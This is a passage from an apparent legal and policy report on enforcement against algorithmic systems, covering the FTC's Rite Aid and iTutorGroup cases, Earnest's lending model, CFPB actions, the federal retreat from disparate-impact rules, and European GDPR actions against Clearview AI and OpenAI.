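The settlement also required Rite Aid to delete the pictures and any models or algorithms derived from them. The FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that harvested Facebook profiles, had already covered algorithms derived from the harvested data. The FTC used the remedy again in its January 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which became final that May. The FTC alleged that Everalbum told users of its photo app that face recognition would stay off unless they chose it, but switched it on automatically, with no way to turn it off, for everyone outside three US states and the European Union.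 Perkins Coie's *Everalbum Settles FTC Claims Alleging Deceptive Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) called the model-deletion requirement unprecedented, but the Cambridge Analytica order came earlier.

In 2022 the agency applied the remedy to WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-management app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* describes this as the remedy's first use under the federal children's privacy law. The FTC says the companies it has barred from training models on "ill-gotten data" also include the doorbell-camera maker Ring, the education platform Edmodo and the antivirus firm Avast.

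Those orders rest on the idea that a company should not keep a model built from data it had no right to have, or no right to use as it did. That reasoning fits Rite Aid less well. The FTC charged that the company used shoppers' pictures carelessly, not that photographing them was unlawful in itself, and it left Rite Aid off its "ill-gotten data" list. There was also less to destroy, because vendors supplied the software and the FTC did not allege that anyone had trained a model on Rite Aid's images.

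Deleting the watchlist probably mattered more, because it held accusations against tens of thousands of people, many of them unnamed. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete what they had received, but Morrison Foerster notes an exception for government entities, so any police force with copies could keep them.

### Whether Rite Aid is a template

Many observers saw the case as a model for others. Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, called the order "a baseline for what a comprehensive algorithmic fairness program should look like", and Conventus Law published commentary calling the settlement a "blueprint" for companies. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center told The Record that he hoped it was the beginning of a trend. In a March 2024 letter, the Office of Senator Hirono (2024) urged the FTC to use every available tool against discriminatory surveillance.

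As far as public sources show, the Rite Aid case has not led to a trend of similar cases. The FTC's list of its AI work up to January 2025 contains none. The closest entry is a complaint about Snap's chatbot, which the FTC referred to the Justice Department. The FTC's cases against the face-recognition vendor IntelliVision and the scanner maker Evolv also involved security technology, but both concerned marketing claims. Chien and colleagues searched a decade of FTC actions up to May 2025, and their main table of algorithmic discrimination matters includes no other FTC case. Neither source covers the past year and a half, but the FTC's better-known AI cases from that period, such as those against Workado and Air AI, are about false claims.

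The best argument for reading the case broadly is that its legal theory applies easily to other systems. Morrison Foerster points out that a company is responsible for how it uses off-the-shelf software, and that Bedoya saw similar problems in résumé screening, advertising and pricing. An employer that buys a screening tool, never tests it and ignores complaints has made much the same mistakes as Rite Aid.

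But the employer's mistakes would be much harder to prove. A face match can be shown to be wrong if, for example, it places the same person in the Bronx and Los Angeles on one afternoon. No comparable check exists for a rejected job application, because nobody knows how the applicant would have performed. Rite Aid's customers also knew they had been accused, and they complained, whereas a rejected applicant gets a form email. Rite Aid's neglect was also unusually complete. A retailer that had run a few mediocre tests would be a closer case, and the complaint sets no accuracy threshold for judging it.

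The precedent is also politically limited. The commissioners approved the case 3–0, but all three were Democrats because both Republican seats were vacant. Rite Aid was bankrupt and had already stopped using the technology, so it had little reason to fight, and the legal theory was not tested in court.

The FTC's decision in August 2026 to stop enforcing disparate-impact claims does not rule out a similar case, because race and sex are not part of the charge. It would be just as valid if the errors had affected everyone equally. Morrison Foerster described Rite Aid as the FTC's first action under the FTC Act based on alleged algorithmic bias, but the current commissioners could bring the same unfairness charge without alleging bias.

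## Discrimination in hiring and lending: iTutorGroup and Earnest

The FTC could act against Rite Aid without proving that the company treated anyone worse because of race, but hiring and lending cases usually rest entirely on unequal treatment, so the enforcer has to prove it. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup settled an EEOC lawsuit over software that allegedly enforced an age limit. In 2025 the student lender Earnest settled with the Massachusetts attorney general over a scoring model that allegedly penalized Black and Hispanic applicants through data about their colleges. Federal agencies could still bring the iTutorGroup case today, but they have given up the legal theory behind the main claim against Earnest.

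### iTutorGroup's age limit

iTutorGroup, the brand name of three affiliated companies, hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In early 2020 Wendy Pincus, who was over 55, applied with her real date of birth, and the software turned her down at once. About a day later she applied again with the same information but a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview, according to Legal Dive.

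Pincus filed a charge with the EEOC. The agency alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that it had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants as a result (EEOC, 2023). After settlement talks failed, the agency sued in May 2022 under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act.

This was an unusually easy case of disparate treatment. Intent is usually the hardest part to prove, because employers rarely write down that they don't want older workers. If the EEOC was right, iTutorGroup had written age limits into its software. The agency did not need hiring statistics or evidence that anyone at the company disliked older people. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act has a narrow exception for jobs that genuinely require an age limit, but teaching English online would hardly qualify. Pincus had also run something close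 to a controlled experiment by changing one fact and getting a different result.

Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that people should have a right to run such tests by resubmitting a decision with altered inputs to see whether the outcome changes. Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they obtained some evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they obtained none.

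The coding explains some of this contrast. Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalizes applicants over 50, so people with strong claims tended to be counted as having evidence. Stewart also acknowledges that the cases reaching court are not typical. Still, the proposal would help people in Pincus's position, since few rejected applicants would think to lie about their age and try again.

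The companies denied the allegations. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023), they disputed that the tutors were employees, because the Age Discrimination in Employment Act does not protect independent contractors. The parties planned to exchange evidence on that question first and on the rejected applicants later, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*. If the case had continued, the employment status of remote gig workers would have been its hardest issue, much harder than the software.

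iTutorGroup settled in August 2023, and the judge approved the decree that September. The $365,000 payment comes to less than $1,825 for each rejected applicant. The company may not ask for a date of birth before making a job offer, and may not screen applicants by age or sex. Most of the other terms apply only if it starts hiring American tutors again, which it said it had no plans to do. It would then have to invite the rejected applicants to interview and give recruiters four-hour training sessions that the EEOC had approved. The injunction lasts until 2028, or for three years after hiring resumes if that is later.

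The iTutorGroup case may not have involved AI, although many reports called it the EEOC's first AI discrimination case. Akin's *EEOC Settles Over Recruiting Software in Possible First Ever AI-Related Case* says it is unclear what AI tools, if any, the company used. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) points out that rejecting people whose birth dates are already known requires no AI or machine learning. Greenberg Traurig's *EEOC Secures First Workplace Artificial Intelligence Settlement* reports that Charlotte Burrows, then the EEOC's chair, linked the case to the agency's new AI initiative, which encouraged the AI label.

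The doubters are right that the technology was simple, since a spreadsheet formula could have done the same job. The case belongs among actions against algorithmic systems, but it is poor evidence of how the EEOC would handle a model that learned its own criteria. Such a model could mark down applicants with early graduation years or long work histories without ever seeing a birth date. Changing the birth date on the form would then not reveal the discrimination, and the employer could truthfully say that it had never told the software to reject anyone for age.

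### Earnest's scoring model

Earnest mainly makes and refinances private student loans. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office settled with the company through an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which a state files in court in place of a lawsuit. The document describes Earnest's lending process in detail. Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of the law.

"Knockout rules" first automatically rejected applicants who failed to meet a threshold. A model then scored the rest, and the score influenced both approval and the interest rate. The early refinancing model was a scorecard, in which staff chose the variables and weights they thought would predict default.

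One of those variables was the cohort default rate, a US Department of Education figure for how often a college's borrowers default on their loans. An applicant from a college with a high rate could lose points no matter how reliably they had repaid their own debts. The state alleged that the variable was more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than White applicants, and that it led to lower approval rates and worse terms for them. Earnest stopped using it in this model in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement.

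The state also alleged that, until June 2023, a knockout rule rejected anyone without at least a green card before Earnest had looked at their ability to repay. Until 2018, underwriters could also override the model at their own discretion, guided by a five-page list of factors with no policy on how to balance them. For example, they could offer a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. According to the state, Earnest designed a later model partly to reproduce the decisions from this process, and never tested its models for disparate impact.

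Earnest's rejection letters were also inaccurate. When staff declined an application, they picked reasons from a drop-down menu that at various times lacked some of the educational variables the models used. If the real reason was missing, they chose another one. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. Sometimes that model failed to produce one, and an employee had to work out why the lending model had rejected the applicant without any insight into how it had produced that result.

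*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) puts the AI models first, although the scorecard behind the race claim was not much more sophisticated than iTutorGroup's software. The cases differ legally because nobody alleged that Earnest had designed its model to use race, so the state had to argue from the model's effects.

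### A disparate impact calculation

The settlement does not include approval rates, so this example uses invented numbers to illustrate the argument. Suppose a lender receives refinancing applications from 1,000 White and 200 Black borrowers and approves 600 of the White applicants (60%) and 84 of the Black applicants (42%). The ratio of the lower approval rate to the higher is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70.

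Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible disparate impact. The rule comes from the EEOC's hiring guidelines, and lenders often borrow it. In this example the model fails. If dropping the college default rate led the lender to approve 100 Black applicants instead of 84, the ratio would rise to 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83, and the model would pass.

However, passing or failing this test does not determine whether a lender has a legal problem. The table also shows how far each gap exceeds what chance would produce. Courts have often treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as unlikely to be due to chance.

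| Example | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the default-rate variable | 600 of 1,000 | 84 of 200 | 0.70 | 4.7 |
| Without it | 600 of 1,000 | 100 of 200 | 0.83 | 2.6 |
| Very small lender | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| Lender that approves almost everyone | 980 of 1,000 | 180 of 200 | 0.92 | 5.8 |

The second lender passes, although a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times. The very small lender fails, but one more approval would raise its ratio to 0.83. The last lender passes comfortably even though it rejects Black applicants five times as often as White applicants (10% versus 2%).

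Chien and colleagues note that the EEOC itself calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Under the legal test, the person suing has to identify a particular practice and show that it causes a significant disparity. The company can then justify the practice as serving a legitimate business need, but it can still lose if another practice would have met the same need with less disparity.

The Earnest dispute would probably have depended on those later steps. Earnest could have argued that a college's default rate helps predict whether its graduates will repay, which is presumably true to some extent. The state could have replied that an applicant's own income and repayment history are better evidence. It could also have pointed out that Earnest dropped the variable from its refinancing model and kept lending, so the company would have had difficulty arguing that it needed it. The parties settled,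 so no judge weighed these arguments.

An investigation can also find no violation. In November 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained that Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, had given him twenty times his wife's credit limit although they shared their finances. New York's Department of Financial Services reviewed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In March 2021 it reported that women and men with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results, and that it had found no violation of fair lending law. Spouses who share their finances can still have different credit histories, and so get different limits. The department did criticize the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

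The Apple Card inquiry found no violation, and it is valuable because agencies seldom publish investigations that clear a company. A suspicious difference between two applicants' outcomes is a reason to investigate, but it may have an innocent explanation. Pincus's two applications were far stronger evidence because only the birth date differed. The Apple Card finding does not settle whether credit histories themselves reflect past discrimination, because the department compared people with similar credit characteristics.

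### What Earnest agreed to

Earnest paid $2.5 million to the state, and the attorney general may decide how to use it, so the money might not reach borrowers. The conditions go much further than iTutorGroup's. No current or future Earnest model may use the college default rate or the school's rank. The company had to end the green-card rule, and it may not ask applicants for access to their social media accounts.

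Earnest must also test its lending models and knockout rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep an inventory of its models that includes each one's training data, parameters and test results. An internal team oversees this work, and employees must be able to report concerns about bias without repercussions. Earnest must also ensure that its credit models are interpretable and be able to check that each reason in a rejection letter is accurate.

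These terms address the main difficulty in algorithmic discrimination cases, which is that only the company has the data. Earnest must keep each applicant's inputs, the model's prediction and the final decision, and the attorney general can request the raw data on Massachusetts consumers. If Earnest used all the time the settlement allows, its first compliance report was due around June 2026, with annual reports for three years after that. The settlement does not require anyone to publish these reports. It also sets no numerical standard for a fair model, so Earnest must first decide what counts as passing, though the state can challenge that decision.

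### The CFPB and automated decisions

The CFPB had warned lenders about practices like Earnest's drop-down menu. Its *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) says that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give applicants specific and accurate reasons for its decisions, and that not understanding the model is no defense. The circular also warns that software that explains a model's decisions afterwards only approximates what the model did, and that the lender must be able to check those explanations.

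The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023) addressed the Bureau's own sample forms, which contain a checklist of common reasons. A lender cannot tick the closest reason on the list if it isn't the real one. This duty comes from Regulation B, so Massachusetts could still charge Earnest with violating it in July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew both circulars.

The Bureau's main penalties for faulty algorithms came in cases unrelated to discrimination. In August 2022 it acted against Hello Digit, a $5-a-month savings app whose algorithm analyzed customers' checking accounts and moved money into savings for them. The company promised that it "never transfers more than you can afford" and guaranteed against overdrafts.

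The CFPB found that Hello Digit's algorithm routinely caused overdrafts, that the company received complaints about them daily, and that it often refused to reimburse customers as promised. Hello Digit had received nearly 70,000 reimbursement requests since 2017. The CFPB charged the company with deception and fined it $2.7 million. Hello Digit also had to pay customers at least $68,145, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB enters into consent order with fintech company* (2022).

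As in the DoNotPay case, the regulator could compare a promise with the results without having to explain the algorithm's mistakes. The fine was far larger than DoNotPay's payment, partly because the CFPB, unlike the FTC, can impose civil penalties for a first offence.

A month earlier, the CFPB had fined Bank of America over an automated fraud filter. The bank issued the prepaid cards on which California and other states paid unemployment benefits, and fraud rose sharply during the pandemic. Federal law requires banks to reasonably investigate errors that cardholders report. According to the CFPB's (2022) consent order, Bank of America instead used the filter to handle these reports from September 28, 2020, to June 8, 2021. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* describes the filter as a simple set of flags that automatically froze accounts.

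The filter froze the benefits of thousands of legitimate cardholders. People trying to get their money back spent hours on hold, and the bank often sent them to a state agency it knew was overwhelmed. The bank also used the filter retroactively to reject some claims it had already investigated and paid.

The CFPB called these practices unfair and abusive and fined the bank $100 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million. The Bureau also expected customers to receive hundreds of millions of dollars. In its case summary, *Bank of America, N.A*, the Bureau says the bank relied solely on a filter that it knew or should have known would make mistakes. That reasoning closely resembles the FTC's later charge against Rite Aid, but Bank of America's customers had lost access to money, which made the injury much easier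 to establish.

The Bureau did not mention artificial intelligence in either announcement, so a keyword search for AI cases would miss both. Together, the two cases cost the companies far more than iTutorGroup and Earnest paid. They suggest that a regulator can punish a harmful algorithm fairly easily when the harm appears on a bank statement and the law already specifies how the company should have treated its customers.

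### The federal withdrawal

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to deprioritize enforcement of disparate-impact rules. According to the order, these rules presume discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes, which pushes employers to consider race to protect themselves.

Critics reply that a difference in outcomes only starts a case, because the company can still justify its practice. They also argue that without disparate impact liability, there is little protection against software that disadvantages people without anyone intending it. The government's concern is most convincing when companies treat the four-fifths ratio as a target. It is harder to apply to Earnest, which could have stopped using the college default rate for everyone without looking at any applicant's race.

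In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC had told staff in an internal memo to close pending charges based only on disparate impact by the end of the month. Workers could still sue on their own, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment statute in 1991 and a president cannot repeal it. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw says the EEOC will prioritize charges of intentional discrimination involving AI, but that employers need not worry about the agency bringing disparate-impact claims over hiring technology. Another case like iTutorGroup would therefore still fit the agency's priorities.

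The CFPB retreated further. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), acting director Russell Vought explained why the Bureau was withdrawing 67 documents, including a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring. He wrote that the Bureau would issue guidance only when it was necessary and reduced compliance costs, and that it was reducing enforcement to what statutes require, partly because the FTC, the Justice Department, state attorneys general and other regulators do overlapping work. He also wrote that companies had no strong reason to rely on guidance that was never binding.

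The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, responds in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the notice does not question the content of any of the documents. That is slightly too strong, because Vought criticized one opinion on bank fees and said that many of the documents went beyond the law. But he did not specifically object to the circulars on algorithms. The argument about overlap is also weaker now that the FTC has dropped disparate-impact claims too.

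The Bureau also tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees in April 2025, but a federal judge halted the dismissals within days. That July, Congress cut the cap on the Bureau's funding by nearly half. Brad Lander, then New York City's comptroller, accused the administration of "dismantling" the agency and called on the city and state to fill the gap, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

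The CFPB had stopped using disparate impact before its rule removed the theory from Regulation B in July 2026. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) cites the Bureau's spring report to Congress, which says the Bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The OCC also removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair lending exams, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

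The Bureau argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks the wording about effects that supports disparate-impact claims under other statutes. Opponents included state attorneys general and members of Congress, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). They can reasonably answer that congressional reports from 1976 endorsed an "effects test" for credit. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading. Since 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute, which gives the lawsuit against the rule a better chance.

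### States and private plaintiffs

States have taken over some of this work. FBT Gibbons' *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the Earnest settlement as one of several state actions that followed the federal retreat. The settlement's ban on using college default rates covers all of Earnest's models, so borrowers outside Massachusetts should benefit too.

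The new federal rule could make the next such case harder, because Massachusetts relied partly on the federal credit act when it alleged disparate impact. But the state also alleged that using the variable and failing to test the models were unfair under its own consumer protection law. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep checking for disparate impact because they can still be liable under the federal Fair Housing Act and many state laws. In states without such laws, mortgage applicants are therefore better protected than people seeking other kinds of credit.

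Private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the agencies' priorities. SafeRent settled with Massachusetts rental applicants who said its tenant-screening scores had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic housing-voucher holders. The most closely watched suit is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in a California federal court in 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and that its screening tools discriminated against him by race, age and disability.

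Workday argued that the discrimination statutes did not cover it because it does not employ the people it screens. In 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley's position on coverage. That July the judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025 the judge conditionally certified a collective action on the age claim, which allows other applicants aged 40 or over to join.

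In that decision, the court did not find that the software discriminates. According to Seyfarth Shaw, a law firm that represents employers, the case was moving into discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. The plaintiffs planned to find other applicants through Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Google and X. Workday will be able to explain how its tools work and argue that employers control their use.

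Discovery could give Mobley the kind of evidence that Pincus got by changing her birth date, but on a much larger scale and about a far more complicated system. Mobley also faces a legal obstacle that Pincus did not. Two federal appeals courts have held that the age act allows disparate-impact claims by employees but not by job applicants, though their rulings do not bind judges in California.

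## Clearview AI and ChatGPT before European data protection authorities

European data protection authorities have less to prove than the American enforcers in the Rite Aid and Earnest cases, who had to argue from what the systems did to people. Under the GDPR, a company that handles personal data without a legal basis breaks the law even if nobody loses anything. Authorities used this rule against Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and found serious breaches in both cases. As far as public reports show, they have collected no money from either company.

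### A search engine for faces

Clearview's software collects every picture with a face in it from openly accessible pages on millions of websites, according to the French authority's decision, CNIL (2022). It turns each face into a biometric code that it can compare with others. A customer uploads a photo of someone and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from. The privacy group noyb says Clearview claims to hold more than 60 billion photos.

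Unlike Rite Aid's watchlist, Clearview's database covers anyone who appears in an online photo, including people in the background of someone else's. Clearview would break European law even if every match were correct, and better accuracy makes the intrusion worse.

Clearview mainly advertises to police forces, but noyb says Walmart and Bank of America have used it too. Lists that BuzzFeed published in 2020 covered 2,228 police forces, other institutions and companies, according to Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024). Most of them were on free trials, which usually lasted 30 days. Dutch police had run between 51 and 100 searches.

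### The same findings in six countries

In May 2021 Privacy International and three allied groups complained about Clearview to the authorities in the UK, France, Italy, Greece and Austria. All five found its practices unlawful, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. The Dutch authority later investigated and reached the same conclusion.

The central finding was that Clearview had no legal basis for processing personal data. The GDPR lists six, including consent, which Clearview never asked for, and a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not override. The Italian authority, the Garante, ruled that the company's interest did not qualify, according to *Facial recognition* (2022), a summary on the European Data Protection Board's website. The GDPR also bans processing biometric data that identify a person, with a few exceptions, and the Dutch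 authority found that Clearview had breached this ban as well.

Clearview had also failed to tell people that it held their data, and it handled access requests badly. It left two Dutch requests unanswered, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. The Greek case began with one person who was dissatisfied with how Clearview had handled their request (EDPB, *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros*, 2022). Clearview had also not appointed a representative in the EU, which the GDPR requires of companies outside the EU that fall under it.

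| Authority | Date of decision | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid in April 2025 |
| UK | May 2022 | Just over £7.5 million | Tribunal overturned it in 2023; appeals continue |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid in April 2025 |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | €5.2 million penalty added in April 2023; both unpaid in April 2025 |
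| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | Up to €5.1 million more if the breaches continue; unpaid in April 2025 |

France added its penalty because Clearview sent no proof within two months that it had obeyed the order to stop collecting French data and delete what it held, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023). With this penalty, the four EU authorities have imposed €95.7 million. News reports usually round this to €100 million, which would be about right if the Dutch authority also charged its maximum penalty for non-compliance. Austria's authority declared Clearview's practices illegal but did not fine the company.

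In April 2025 the Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) and Italy's IrpiMedia reported that Clearview had paid none of its fines. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reported that noyb still described the fines as unpaid that October.

### Why Clearview can ignore the fines

Clearview says that it has no place of business or customers in the EU, and that none of its activities fall under the GDPR (Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024)). This argument is doubtful, because the GDPR also applies to foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. But Clearview has not had to win it. The company sent no written reply to the French investigator's report, and it filed no objection to the Dutch decision, so it lost the right to appeal.

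Having no business in Europe protects Clearview very well from enforcement. The Dutch authority cannot collect its fine directly in the United States, American courts generally refuse to enforce fines that foreign governments impose, and Clearview has no known European assets to seize. Its servers are also outside the EU. A spokesperson for the Dutch authority told Computable that the authority has no power to make internet providers block Clearview's website, and that a block would achieve little because customers can run searches in other ways. Even notifying the company is difficult. Three years after the Italian fine, Guido Scorza, a Garante commissioner, was working with the FTC to notify Clearview officially, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025).

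Clearview behaves differently where courts can enforce rulings against it. In June 2024 it settled consolidated American privacy lawsuits in Illinois, without admitting liability, for what lawyers thought could be more than $50 million. Computable also notes that pressure from civil rights groups led Clearview to stop selling the software to American companies. American courts are more willing to enforce a foreign judgment that compensates a private person than one that punishes, so damages won by European users might be easier to enforce there than a fine. Clearview would presumably argue that the European court had no jurisdiction over it.

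Authorities and campaigners have since turned to Clearview's directors. Aleid Wolfsen, then chair of the Dutch authority, said in 2024 that it would examine whether it could fine them personally, on the basis that they knew about the breaches, could have stopped them and chose not to. The authority also looked into an arrest warrant that would apply if they entered the EU, and said it would press for new laws if nothing else worked.

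In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR allows member states to add criminal penalties, and Austria has done so for some violations. Prosecutors can use EU-wide procedures, which Schrems says are used even for stolen bikes, and can pursue individuals, who would risk arrest when travelling in Europe. This looks like the most promising route, because an executive may want to visit Europe even if the company never does business there, but it depends on a prosecutor taking the case.

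The fines may still have some effect on customers. *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*, in Privacy Laws & Business, quotes Wolfsen as saying that because Clearview is illegal, using it is illegal too. A police force that wants its evidence to hold up in court has reason to heed that. Bits of Freedom, the Dutch digital rights group whose complaint preceded the fine, told Computable that it suspected, without firm evidence, that the police still used the service. Clearview's American business continues. *Clearview stories*, by Cushing and Masnick, describes US immigration enforcement as "throwing money" at the company.

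### The British appeal

The UK is the only place in Europe where Clearview has contested a fine, so courts there have examined its legal position most closely. A tribunal overturned the penalty in 2023 because only law enforcement bodies outside the UK used the service, as DIGIT reported. In October 2025 a higher tribunal allowed part of the regulator's appeal. Clearview then took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from October 19 to 21, 2026. News outlets have not yet reported a judgment.

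Clearview argues that it does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). The second claim is plausible. Scraped photos do not usually come with the subject's country of residence, so Clearview might be unable to delete British faces without deleting many others. An enforceable deletion order from one country could therefore hurt the company far more than a fine.

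Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, outlines the issues using a document by Privacy International, which supports the regulator. The court must first decide whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK. If it does, Privacy International says the appeal must fail, because Clearview claims no state immunity for its own activities. If it does not, the court must decide whether its work "relates to" monitoring by its police customers, and then whether it escapes British law because those customers are foreign states. Privacy International argues that only governments can claim that protection, not their private suppliers.

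On the first issue, Clearview can fairly say that its software identifies nobody until a customer uploads a photo, but it collects the pictures continuously, before any search, and a search can show where a person has appeared over many years. If the company won on the last issue, British data protection law would barely apply to it, because its remaining business is work for foreign police. The ruling will not bind courts in the EU, but it will interpret the EU regulation as well as the British version, according to Crane (2026) in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*.

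### Italy blocks ChatGPT

OpenAI also had no European office when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, but it had many European users. On March 20, 2023, a data breach let some of them see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante used its emergency powers to forbid OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew the service there.

On April 11 the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met certain conditions, and ChatGPT returned on April 28. By then OpenAI had published a privacy notice, given users a way to keep their data out of training and added an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary by the law professor Theodore Christakis. The age check relied on what users said about themselves. When the service returned, the Garante had not yet decided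 whether OpenAI could lawfully train its models on personal data.

The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated November 2 of that year. It published the decision on December 20, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026). The authority held that OpenAI had:

- not reported the March 2023 breach to it;
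- not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it started;
- given people inadequate information about the use of their data;
- had no system for verifying users' ages;
- not run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. Christakis thinks the findings were hard to contest but questions the size of the fine, which was three quarters of Italy's fine against Clearview for mass collection of biometric data.

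OpenAI asked the Court of Rome to annul the decision. On March 21, 2025, the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million, which it did in May. Unlike Clearview, OpenAI had a European business to protect.

### The Rome judgment

The court annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026. OpenAI had raised ten objections, and Tribunale di Roma (2026) deals only with the first, that the Garante had lost the power to act. The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR or whether the fine was too high.

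The court decided the case based on the dates. OpenAI created its Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, four days after the breach, but the Irish Data Protection Commission did not formally recognise it as OpenAI's European establishment until February 15, 2024. From that date, Ireland led cross-border cases about the company under the one-stop-shop rule. The Garante had opened its proceedings twenty days before that date, lawfully in the court's view, but issued the fine almost nine months after it.

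The Garante argued that the breaches it punished had ended before Ireland took the lead, while every national authority could still act. It had sent Ireland only the matters it regarded as continuing. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which says that a company that sets up in the EU during a case benefits from the one-stop-shop, and that the case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made. The opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing breaches. The Garante read this as excluding finished ones, but the judge thought "mainly" showed that finished breaches were covered too.

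The judge also gave two practical reasons. It is not always clear whether a breach has ended, so a test that depends on it would leave companies and authorities unsure which authority was in charge. Courts would also have to examine the merits to decide whether the authority had been allowed to examine them. Other national authorities had handed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, accept that the Garante's power may have been open to question but argue that the court never showed how Ireland could have acquired it. Ireland's authority comes from the Irish establishment, and much of the conduct predates that establishment. The clearest example is the duty to report the data breach, which fell due within 72 hours, before OpenAI had created its Irish company. If neither Italy nor Ireland can punish that failure, no authority can.

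The court's reading of the opinion is reasonable given the wording, and its rule is easy to apply. But the judgment lists as a point in the opinion's favour that a clear cut-off reduces the risk of no authority considering itself in charge. Christakis and Monga describe exactly that outcome, and the judge did not address it. The judgment mentions an exception that may offer a solution, under which a national authority can act if the lead authority declines a case. If Ireland says that it cannot judge the launch period, Italy might have a claim to try again, if time limits allow.

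The ruling could also guide other foreign companies. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment. Christakis and Monga point out that if DeepSeek opened a recognised EU establishment before any of them issued a fine, the Rome court's reasoning would take the case away from all of them. Clearview could not do the same, since the decisions against it are already final. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) describes a company's choice of country, and the speed of recognition there, as "a strategic lever for risk management".

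This is still the decision of a single first-instance judge. In June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, according to PPC Land (2026). An appeal might also lead to a reference to the EU's Court of Justice, which Christakis and Monga would like to see. ADVANT Nctm expects that Ireland will "presumably" take up the allegations but does not say that it has begun. Christakis wrote in March that no other European authority had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, three years after several of them opened investigations.

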